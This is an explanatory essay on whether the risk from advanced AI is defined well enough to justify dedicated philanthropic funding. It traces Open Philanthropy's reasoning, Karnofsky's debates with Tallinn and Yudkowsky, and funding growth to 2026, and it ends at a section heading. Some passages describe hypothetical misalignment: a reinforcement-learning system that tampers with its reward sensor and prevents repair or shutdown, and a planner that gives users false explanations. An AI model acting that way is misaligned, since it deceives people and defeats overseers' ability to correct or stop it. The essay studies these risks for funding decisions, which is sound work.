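# Is the risk from advanced AI defined well enough to justify dedicated philanthropic funding?

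## What is being asked, and how much money is involved

Philanthropic funding for AI risk pays for work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm on a global scale. This work includes technical research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, policy research, and training for people who might do either. The field began with a small group of private donors in the 2000s, as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, and for years a few million dollars paid for most of its work. Its largest funder expects to commit more than a billion dollars in 2026. Donors still disagree about whether anyone understands the danger well enough to spend that money sensibly.

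The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it funds, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of donors in the field. Coefficient Giving has published much of its reasoning, but under individual names. In *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, it said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed.

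### Why this is a funder's question

Whether the danger is real and whether a donor should pay to reduce it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Money given to AI research can't also go to vaccines. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes a "bar", or minimum, for cost-effective giving. Before the organisation enters a field, its staff try to find out whether the field contains enough grants that would do more good than that minimum.

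A donor can believe that AI might kill everyone and still decline to give, because no available grant seems likely to change the odds or because researchers will know far better what to do in ten years. A small grant can also be worth making when catastrophe seems unlikely, if the harm it might avert is enormous. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) separated the question of whether the risk is real from the question of whether to fund work on it from the start. In the 2015 cause report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they described looking for good arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for, and noted that this is a different claim from saying the risks may never materialise.

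### What the terms mean

Much of the argument concerns AI that nobody had built when the funding began, so funders needed a name for it. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wrote it to explain why the organization planned to make AI a priority. He thought this definition left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a longer one that a system can meet in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives the transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or most of the world's wages in 2016. Or it could itself be the technology that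 drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. "Artificial general intelligence" usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and "superintelligence" means one that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. Transformative AI needn't be either. A system that was superb at a few areas of science and useless at everything else could qualify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says the term spread among scholars because AI might transform society without human-level abilities.

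The bar is also much higher than it sounds. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misread it, probably because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

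Two further terms grade harm by its size. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a global scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. A pandemic that killed a fifth of the world's population would count even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen without any deaths. For example, a government that watched its subjects too closely for any opposition to form would qualify if it ruled the whole world and lasted forever.

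Another pair of terms sorts harm by its cause. Misuse risk is the chance that people cause serious harm by using AI for harmful ends, as when terrorists have an AI system design the pathogen for that pandemic. Misalignment risk is the chance that an AI system causes serious harm by pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Karnofsky gave an example in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay with the same main title as the 2015 report. It comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A program that learns Atari games this way takes the game's score as its reward and gets good at the game. A far more capable system, with access to the world outside the game, could discover a better strategy that is still, formally, a correct solution to the problem the designers set. It could tamper with the sensor that reports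 the reward so that it always shows the maximum, then keep anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off.

Karnofsky called such cases "accident risks". The following year, Dewey used "misalignment risks" for the question of whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), a talk on the programme he ran at Open Philanthropy. The newer label fits better because "accident" suggests a breakdown, and in the Atari case everything works as built.

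Some harms fit neither category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of general-purpose AI, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability) and "systemic" effects such as those on the labour market. Karnofsky also treated job losses separately in 2016, and was inclined to give them less attention because he expected them to come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other funders.

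### Three places where a risk can be vague

A critic who calls AI risk too vague to fund may mean that it is unclear what would happen (the scenario), how likely it is (the probability) or what a grant would change (the remedy). For malaria, by comparison, a funder has a clear account of all three.

Malaria is a familiar risk. An infected mosquito bites a child, who falls ill and may die. The probability comes from counting deaths. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, a Coefficient Giving announcement, cites the World Health Organization's estimate of 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024, about 95% of them in Africa, where three-quarters of the dead were children under five. Prevention can also be priced. A $62.6 million grant to the charity Malaria Consortium pays for more than 16 million insecticide-treated nets in four Nigerian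 states, enough to protect over 27 million people, at just under $4 a net. The running counter on another charity's web page, the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), stood at about 474 million nets funded. The number of deaths a particular campaign prevents is still an estimate, but it is based on counts of deaths and nets.

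Open Philanthropy's early documents on AI look very different. Its 2015 report illustrated the risk with a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that manages a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible ends up converting the Earth into paperclips. Open Philanthropy considered this exact scenario unlikely and used it as an example of a general way things could go wrong. Karnofsky held with moderate confidence that the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years was no less than 10%, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He gave no number for the chance of a catastrophic accident, only a "rough impression" that the overall likelihood was not high, and he expected that he might change his mind within a year.

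The remedy was even less clear. The 2015 report acknowledged that it was hard to know in advance whether work on these problems would ultimately reduce the risk. Campos and Schiff attribute this partly to the fact that some of the harms may appear only in the future, so funders get little feedback on which strategies work. A malaria charity, by contrast, can check a year later whether people are sleeping under the nets.

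Clarity about one of these things doesn't guarantee clarity about the others. Geologists can describe what a supervolcano's eruption would do and estimate from the rock record how often one happens, but no grant would stop it. A laboratory that buys better locks for its pathogen samples knows what it has bought, even if nobody can say how likely a theft was. Calling something "vague" is therefore an incomplete objection until the critic says which part is vague. A funder might reasonably accept a rough probability but hesitate to fund a remedy that nobody can describe.

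### How a funder compares causes

Ideally, funders would calculate how much good each possible grant does per dollar and fund the best ones first. GiveWell gets fairly close to this in global health. Reid reports its estimate that a $10 million grant for contraceptives is about 19 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. When nobody can make such an estimate with confidence, funders in this tradition use three tests instead, which Coefficient Giving treats as proxies for cost-effectiveness. The tests are importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how badly), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how much extra funding would help).

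Lead poisoning passes all three. It causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but drew only $10–15 million a year in philanthropic money before Coefficient Giving launched a fund for it in 2024. There was also good evidence that action works. After a study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the authorities intervened, blood lead levels fell by about 30%.

Karnofsky applied the same tests to AI in 2016. He judged it an outlier in importance, above anything Open Philanthropy had taken on in US policy, and highly neglected, especially by philanthropists. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because the technology was quite possibly more than a century away and work on something so distant and poorly understood "could easily be futile". But he had come to think that some useful technical work was already possible.

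The tests do not remove the vagueness. Importance depends on the scenario and its probability, so it is uncertain if they are uncertain. Tractability is a judgement about the remedy. Only neglectedness can be estimated mostly by adding up other people's budgets. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to give importance significantly more weight and tractability somewhat less, because it finds tractability hard to predict and thinks problems that look hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. This change favours a cause like AI risk, which looked strongest on importance and weakest on tractability.

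A more basic limitation is that people mostly choose between interventions rather than whole causes, as the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Evaluation Frameworks* points out. "AI risk" covers mathematical research, policy work in Washington and fellowships for students. A high score for the cause gives a donor reason to expect good grants somewhere within it, but doesn't show that a particular proposal is one of them.

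### From two small institutes to a billion dollars

In 2015 two small organisations stood out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, did mathematical research on the safety of advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, studied a wider range of threats to humanity's future. Coefficient Giving put their budgets at about $1 million each. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, to pass on to researchers. About 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million.

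The later figures come from Coefficient Giving's autumn 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which is the funder's own latest count.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $1 million | The Future of Humanity Institute's whole budget (£700,000), including work unrelated to AI |
| 2014 | $1.24 million | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's revenue from contributions |
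| 2015 | $10 million | Musk's gift, for a three-year programme of research grants |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (grants that bring more people and institutions into the work) |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same categories |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | The same categories, with $352 million committed in August alone |

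Money for this work has grown roughly a hundredfold in a decade, but the comparison is loose because the early rows in the table are mostly annual budgets, while the later ones are commitments, and grantees will spend some of that money over several years. The $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is for three years, and the more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research is for two. The table excludes biosecurity, which Coefficient Giving counts separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

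The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also expects large sums from other donors in 2026, including $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in this area in 2025. Its estimates for all funders total about $1.8 billion for the year. This total is uncertain because many entries are best guesses and some money may appear twice. The Longview figure, for instance, is roughly double what the group reported for the first half of the year. The bulletin also puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, based on public grants from two of the organisation's funds rather than the funder's own categories.

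Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so AI safety received roughly a third. For 2026 it has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, about the same as it expects to commit to AI safety. The malaria comparison is therefore a practical one, since one organisation, with largely the same donors, is funding both at the same scale. Far more money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

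Neglectedness was the easiest of the three tests for AI to pass in 2016. At these sums it is harder to take for granted, so the case for funding depends more on the other two. Donors and critics fall into three camps. Sceptics hold that the risk is too vague for donors to tell which grants would reduce it, and that funding such work is therefore guesswork. Supporters of early funding answer that when a danger is plausible and the stakes are extreme, it is right to pay for preparation before the details are clear. A third group would spend first on reducing harms that people already suffer, and on resilience and measurement that would be useful in any scenario.

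## The case that the risk is too vague to guide funding

The sceptics' argument took shape around one small charity, the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Its supporters kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it. In May 2011 Karnofsky, who was then running GiveWell with a co-founder, discussed it by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the Institute's work. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, also took part. The edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), includes the emails that the two men exchanged over the following month. Karnofsky and Amodei didn't lay out their doubts as a formal argument, but the doubts fit together roughly like this:

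1. To reduce a risk on purpose, people need to know how the harm would come about.
2. How an AI system might cause a catastrophe depends on its design, and nobody has built such a system yet.
3. So nobody knows well enough how the harm would come about.
4. Work that donors pay for now will therefore probably miss the problem, repeat what later researchers will do better, or make matters worse.
5. Donors have other uses for the money whose effects they understand, so they should prefer those, or wait.

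The argument uses premises about the scenario to support a conclusion about the remedy. Someone could accept all of it and still think AI is extremely dangerous.

Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that this assumed far too much. There might be no bomb, it might look nothing like what people expected, or the steps meant to defuse it might set it off. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were "sufficiently vague" that they would probably not apply to whatever actually happened. Karnofsky was willing to suppose there was a bomb. But he argued that if nobody in the room knows anything about bombs, and a bomb squad may or may not be on the way, their ideas won't help the squad if it arrives, and they have other important problems to work on.

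Karnofsky worried that others would end up repeating the Institute's work. He expected that in any kind of thinking, including thinking about AI, a person working with a computer would surpass unaided humans before a computer could do so alone. Some team with much better tools would then quickly rediscover everything the Institute had found, before anyone built the machine the Institute feared. He compared designing safety tools in 2011 to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

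Tallinn answered that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He said this made him feel like a patient with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if it's too early to expect a good one. This addresses probability and stakes, but not the sceptics' main point. A terminal disease gives a patient every reason to want research, but no reason to take a particular pill. Tallinn gave a better answer in later emails, where he wrote that there was a "zoo" of possible systems and that somebody had to study how likely each one was and how it would behave before it was too late. On this view, reducing the vagueness is itself worth funding. Karnofsky agreed that such questions were worth studying, but he thought the Institute had skipped them and was working on a goal that took the answers for granted.

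The first premise is too strong. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply, although nobody yet knew that bacteria caused it. He didn't need to know the mechanism because he could count the deaths and see that handwashing worked. In 2011, people who wanted to make future AI safe had neither an agreed mechanism nor anything to count. The argument is strong because both were missing, and Karnofsky relied on the missing feedback at least as heavily as on the missing mechanism.

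### Karnofsky's review of the Singularity Institute

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. His colleagues agreed with the decision, but he asked readers to attribute the specific arguments to him alone. He began by summarizing the Institute's case in his own words. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence that far exceeds humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and it will act to maximize the score. Nobody will be able to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of what such a function could reward, so unless its makers take great care, the machine will in effect wipe out humanity. Somebody must therefore work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" function, one that would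 change the world for the better by human standards.

Karnofsky first criticized the Institute's proposed solution. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute had a formal argument that its machine was Friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. The proof could contain a mistake, or its definition of safety could leave out something vital. The machine could also have a flawed model of the world, and the flaw might show only after it had made large changes. Cryptographers still make errors of this kind after decades of practice, even though they get to try again. Karnofsky's main intuition was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and the Institute's plan allowed no trial run.

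None of this makes the scenario less likely, and if anything it makes it worse, because it implies that such a machine would be deadly however carefully people built it.

Yudkowsky, the Institute's founder, asked how anyone could know in advance that so many careful checkers would all miss something. He wrote that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and that a proof was meant to give the project a chance of working, not to guarantee that it would. This is a fair criticism of the 90% failure rate. Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for that number, and it's hard to see where it could come from if the theory is too unformed to evaluate. The complaint that nobody could test the theory beforehand is much harder to answer, and Yudkowsky's reply mostly didn't address it.

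Much of the review concerned the organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. It had few impressive endorsements, and Karnofsky thought it had passed up chances to test itself, for instance by producing commercially viable software. He gave these things a lot of weight because the Institute's mission was not to repeat something that had worked before. A donor who can't judge the plan has to rely mostly on judging the people. Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute at the time, conceded many of the organisational complaints and agreed that its arguments were often vague. He blamed the vagueness on the effort needed to write out hundreds of arguments and responses in precise language.

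In 2012 Karnofsky, the best-known sceptic among funders, also rejected the argument that the stakes were high enough for even a tiny chance of success to justify a donation. Yet he called reducing extinction risks a relatively promising cause. He didn't think anyone yet had a good use for the money, so he advised donors who were set on the cause to put it into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later, and to announce what it was for.

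### The dispute over tools and agents

Most of Yudkowsky's reply dealt with another of Karnofsky's objections, that the Institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best serve some goal, but an agent then takes that action, while a tool only displays it. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver can choose another. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. The difference in a program can be a single line. When Karnofsky sketched his imagined "Google Maps AGI" in code for Tallinn, the last line reported the best action found, where an agent's program would carry out that action.

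Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool, so tools should be the default picture of future AI. He argued that a generally intelligent tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. It could even help people work out how to build a safe agent, making any earlier "Friendliness theory" pointless. He complained that the Institute's literature assumed that AI would be an agent. One paper that its supporters often sent him defined an AI system in its introduction as something that has goals. His objection challenges the risk scenario, because a machine that only displays options has no aims to pursue against anyone. It also challenges the proposed remedy, because Karnofsky believed that the Institute was steering developers towards agents, the more dangerous design.

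Yudkowsky replied that a planner that solves hard problems can't examine every possible plan, so it must take shortcuts, and people often won't be able to check what it finds. If it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by looking whether the protein will fold as predicted. If the designers then score its explanations by their effect on the user, the machine will search for explanations that have the desired effect, and some of those may be false. Yudkowsky also denied that software usually waits for human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a human wouldn't be worth it. He also argued that deciding whether a tool was safer than an agent would require the same experts that the Institute hoped to recruit.

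Muehlhauser added a point about incentives. If six careful teams build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent.

Tallinn had raised a more practical difficulty a year earlier. He argued that anyone could turn a very good predictor into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next step and then took that step. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he wasn't certain. He had also remarked, however, that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the car to it, and he called making that connection "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

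Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, and AI systems in general have developed as Tallinn described. Developers put a language model in a loop that runs some of the model's text as commands, feeds back the results and prompts it for the next step. They also train models by reinforcement learning to complete long tasks from start to finish. Such systems write and run software for hours, often with no human approving each action. Companies use them for much the same reason Yudkowsky gave, which is that a human check at every step is slow and expensive.

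The tool objection has failed as a forecast. Developers now build AI agents, so a donor can no longer dismiss the scenario on the grounds that AI will only offer suggestions. A system that only answers questions may well be safer than one that acts, as Karnofsky said, but this protects nobody if developers build systems that act. However, these agents were not built in the way the 2012 scenario described, which counts in Karnofsky's favour. The Institute's case, as he summarised it, depended on a utility function that programmers would design deliberately. Today's models take most of their abilities from training on huge amounts of data, and no programmer writes out their goals.

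### How a scenario can be both too vague and too specific

Karnofsky's remaining objection seems to contradict the others. He called the Institute's scenario "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears", meaning that it holds only if many separate assumptions are all true. Earlier in the same review, he had called the Institute's arguments "too vague" to rebut sharply.

Karnofsky argued that Friendliness theory would matter only if several specific assumptions held. AI must jump suddenly from specialised programs to general intelligence, before specialised programs have changed the world, or the study of AI, beyond recognition. The resulting machine must be an agent, with goals that its programmers can set separately from its intelligence. Those programmers must also be willing to use the theory, although people racing for power would probably ignore anything that slowed them down.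 If, for illustration, five such assumptions each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five held would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Karnofsky's own estimate was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky's two complaints fit together: the Institute's account of the danger left most of the details open, and its proposed remedy would work only if those details turned out a certain way. For comparison, a town might hear that a storm will one day wreck its harbour, without being told the wind direction, the water level or the date. A two-metre wall along the eastern quay would help only if the water came from the east, rose less than two metres and arrived while ships still used that quay.

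Karnofsky could not use the long list of assumptions to show that the danger itself was small, because the chance of a catastrophe includes every route to it, even those nobody has described. Four independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a total of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. He wrote that the likeliest futures were "the ones we haven't thought of", which is a strong reason to doubt a specific remedy but not a reason to feel safe. He seems to have recognized this. He said he would have found the scenario likely enough to invest in if the only objections had been other common doubts, such as whether AI would arrive soon enough to matter and whether a powerful AI would attack humans rather than bargain with them.

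Muehlhauser replied that the Institute's case needed far fewer assumptions than Karnofsky supposed and did not depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people liked, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. The Institute wanted to gather specialists to study the whole problem, including which research was likely to stay relevant. On this account, donors would be funding experts to work out what safeguards were needed, rather than a particular safeguard.

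Karnofsky granted that his criticisms had less force against this broader mission, but he thought it called for a more impressive organisation. A charity that promises to produce one specific theory can set deadlines, and outsiders can compare it with rivals and criticise the theory. If a charity instead promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best, donors can check very little. The broad grant is still more likely to address the real problem than the narrow one, which will likely fail to do so. Funders in 2026 face the same choice whenever they decide between a defined research project and general support for an institute.

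### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By early 2015 Karnofsky saw misaligned AI as a real risk, and in 2016 he described the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had believed that any topic this important would have its own community of experts. Hardly any computer scientists endorsed the Institute's ideas, so he inferred that they knew a strong argument against those ideas and weren't bothering to make it. His best guess was that the argument had to do with tools and agents.

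In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in AI risk or feared that it would make them look unserious, and didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky considered very similar to the Institute's, though more careful and clear. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it drew a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right values. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that AI researchers had no hidden counterargument. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

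Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning also made him doubt his assumptions that programmers would be able to see how an advanced system reached its conclusions and that tools would be easier to build than agents.

The discovery that nobody had a decisive objection removes one support for the vagueness argument, the inference from the experts' silence. It also weakens the claim that the scenario rested on an odd picture of software. But it doesn't identify a mechanism, and Karnofsky's bomb analogy never depended on what computer scientists thought. If no field has the relevant expertise, that might even help the sceptics, since it means that, in terms of the analogy, there is no bomb squad, and donors have nobody to ask which grants make sense. Karnofsky also acknowledged that he was influenced by his growing support for effective altruism, the movement for using evidence and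 reasoning to do as much good as possible, which made him more inclined to trust arguments that came from it. Readers who don't share that trust have less reason to follow him. Even after he accepted the risk, he remained unsure whether the cause was a good one for a funder, partly because the new attention might have meant it was no longer neglected.

### The same complaint in the academic literature

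Scholars of technology policy have since made a related criticism of the whole literature. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, argues that artificial general intelligence is an illusion that distracts governments from real problems of digital policy. According to the project's summary of an earlier version, *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), Mueller reviewed work in computer science, economics and philosophy and found linked fallacies behind the extinction scenarios. These include the belief that a machine could have a general intelligence like that of humans, and anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to machines.

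This objection to the scenario goes further than Karnofsky's. If the central concept makes no sense, the scenario built on it is impossible, and adding detail won't make it possible. But the funders' case doesn't depend on that concept. Transformative AI can have narrow skills, and such a system could do enormous damage whether or not its intelligence counts as general.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, took a more systematic approach. In September 2024 they searched the academic journal databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" together with "artificial intelligence". The search returned 233 items. They removed duplicates, used the abstracts to select papers in English that were mainly about existential risk and AI's role in it, and dropped some of these on a closer reading, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At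 least two of the three researchers read each one to find out how it defined AI and its risks, how it handled time and probability, and what it assumed about the economic, political and material conditions that AI depends on.

The reviewers found weaknesses in much of the literature. Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with humans. A considerable proportion tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, usually without showing how that could happen. Authors shifted from "AI" to "AGI" and defined the second term badly. Calculations of dates and probabilities were very common, and the reviewers thought these made guesswork look precise. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money, companies and governments needed to build AI. The exceptions included the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity make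 runaway growth in machine intelligence doubtful. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the extinction scenarios were closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize.

The review is useful evidence that published scenarios are often vague, and a donor who relied on these journals would have had a poor guide to what might happen. It is weaker evidence about the risk itself. The researchers chose peer-reviewed papers as a guarantee of rigour, but they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and much of the technical work that funders support appears outside the journals. Their sample included a theological essay on evil machines and a proposal to create humanoid robots as humanity's heirs, neither of which resembles anything an AI safety funder would use to choose a grant. They mostly say that "many" or "some" papers have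 a given fault, so readers can't tell exactly how common each one is. The fault they stress most, the talk of consciousness, doesn't affect the central case of misalignment, because a program can tamper with its own reward signal without being aware of anything.

The review also did not examine remedies. It criticised the scenario and the numbers attached to it, whereas the sceptics conclude that donors cannot tell which grants would help. Testing that conclusion would require comparing what grantees proposed to do with how AI systems turned out.

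## The case for funding early because the stakes are extreme

In Coefficient Giving's 2015 report, the staff who argued for funding work on AI risk agreed with the sceptics that many aspects of the risk were highly uncertain, and they called their own main argument "highly speculative". They still concluded that this extreme uncertainty, "when combined with plausibility and extremely large potential stakes", was a reason to prepare.

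In this argument, uncertainty is a reason to spend. If nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive or how it will behave, nobody can be sure that it is a century away or that it will be harmless. A danger that might kill everyone, and that nobody can rule out, deserves some preparation if preparation can help. People buy fire insurance for similar reasons, since they don't know whether the house will burn but the loss would ruin them. However, an insurer promises a definite payment, and no AI safety grant can promise a result, so the argument depends heavily on whether preparation can help.

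The staff also had to show that the danger from AI was plausible, because uncertainty and high stakes alone would justify preparing for an alien invasion too. They pointed out that humans had come to dominate other species, probably through intelligence, and that evolution had little time to widen the gap between humans and their ancestors. A small difference in intelligence might therefore have enormous effects. AI systems might also learn and run so fast that people could not manage them by trial and error. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe because they know what it has to withstand, but nobody knew how to do the same for a capable AI agent working in many different settings. Machine learning had also made much more progress on getting systems to acquire knowledge than on getting them to acquire suitable goals.

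Another of the staff's reasons was weaker. In 2015, many prominent AI researchers signed an open letter that linked to a list of research priorities that included loss of control. The staff didn't know how many signatories were actually worried about it. They argued that if the signatories were worried, that was a reason to take the problem seriously, and if they had signed without thinking about it, experts were neglecting the question, which was also a reason for concern. Because the staff would have drawn the same conclusion either way, the letter is not much evidence for it.

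The report included a list of things that might make the danger smaller or different:

- Nobody could say with any confidence when machines would match humans at most work.
- Losing control would seem to require an AI that reasons across many subjects. Narrower systems, such as one that reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might change the world so much beforehand that the risks would look entirely different.
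- It would also seem to require an agent, and tools might come first, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012.
- Superior intelligence might bring only limited advantages. A system with a bad goal might also just set its own reward to the maximum and do nothing dangerous.
- Progress from below human level to far above it might be slow. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

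These doubts concern the scenario, but the staff also doubted the remedy, mainly because they thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. Other people might do the most important work later, when the danger was closer and easier to understand, making early efforts redundant or inefficient. Karnofsky had made much the same objection to Tallinn in 2011.

The staff gave three reasons to fund work early. First, the danger might come sooner than expected. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years. Second, a research field takes years to mature, so waiting for a clear danger could mean starting too late. Third, some of the work would help with nearer problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, even if it did nothing about the distant ones. These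 are good reasons to think early work could matter, but they don't establish which work would. The staff also thought it was too early to campaign for regulation because they considered the policy options poorly understood.

### The 2016 decision and hits-based giving

A year later Karnofsky announced in a post for Coefficient Giving that AI would be a major priority. The commitment was mostly senior staff time, because he saw few grants ready to be made. He planned to review the decision after about a year.

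Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years supported the decision in two ways. The first was through expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. A problem with a 10% chance of arising has to be ten times as bad as a certain one to matter as much, and Karnofsky thought the stakes more than met that bar. Second, the estimate strengthened the case for early research. He had previously given a lot of weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical work done now would be irrelevant. That argument is less convincing if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, since some of today's methods may still be in use. A donor can therefore fund work aimed at early arrival and accept that it may be wasted otherwise.

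Before the announcement, Open Philanthropy's staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they didn't know well, making a particular effort to find critics. They spoke to 25, mostly tenure-track academics and senior researchers at private labs, and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive but had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent people the staff suspected were very sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky said the conversations made him and his colleagues slightly more positive. A slight shift seems about right, since people who hadn't studied the danger could hardly confirm it and some of the likeliest opponents were missing.

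He also published his reservations. He had limited information about when transformative AI might come, and his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber. Talk of risk could encourage exaggerated press coverage and lead to premature regulation. AI companies and academics might do all the useful work without help from donors. Catastrophic accidents might also prove fairly easy to prevent, which would make early work look like a waste.

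Karnofsky went ahead because of what Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving, in which a donor accepts that most grants may fail because a few large successes can make up for the rest. Suppose a donor makes ten grants of $1 million each. Nine achieve nothing, and the tenth does as much good as $50 million spent on the donor's next-best cause. Together, the ten grants did five times as much good as the same $10 million would have done there. On this view a donor doesn't need to be confident that a grant will work, but the chance of success still has to be high enough. If only one grant in a hundred did that much good, the donor would spend $100 million to achieve what $50 million could have achieved elsewhere.

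Donors can usually find out afterwards whether a grant was a hit. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and farmers then harvested much more grain. A successful AI safety grant might have no such measurable result, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Donors can see whether researchers published useful methods and whether AI developers adopted them, but they can't easily tell whether those methods averted a disaster. The hits-based approach gives donors a reason to tolerate failed grants, but no way to estimate how often AI safety grants succeed.

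Karnofsky's partial solution was to prefer grants that might be useful in many different futures, above all grants that increased the number of technically skilled people working on AI risk. He thought this could help even if their first projects failed. This is a sensible response to a vague scenario, because trained researchers can change direction as the danger becomes clearer.

### Why vague probabilities can make a catastrophe harder to ignore

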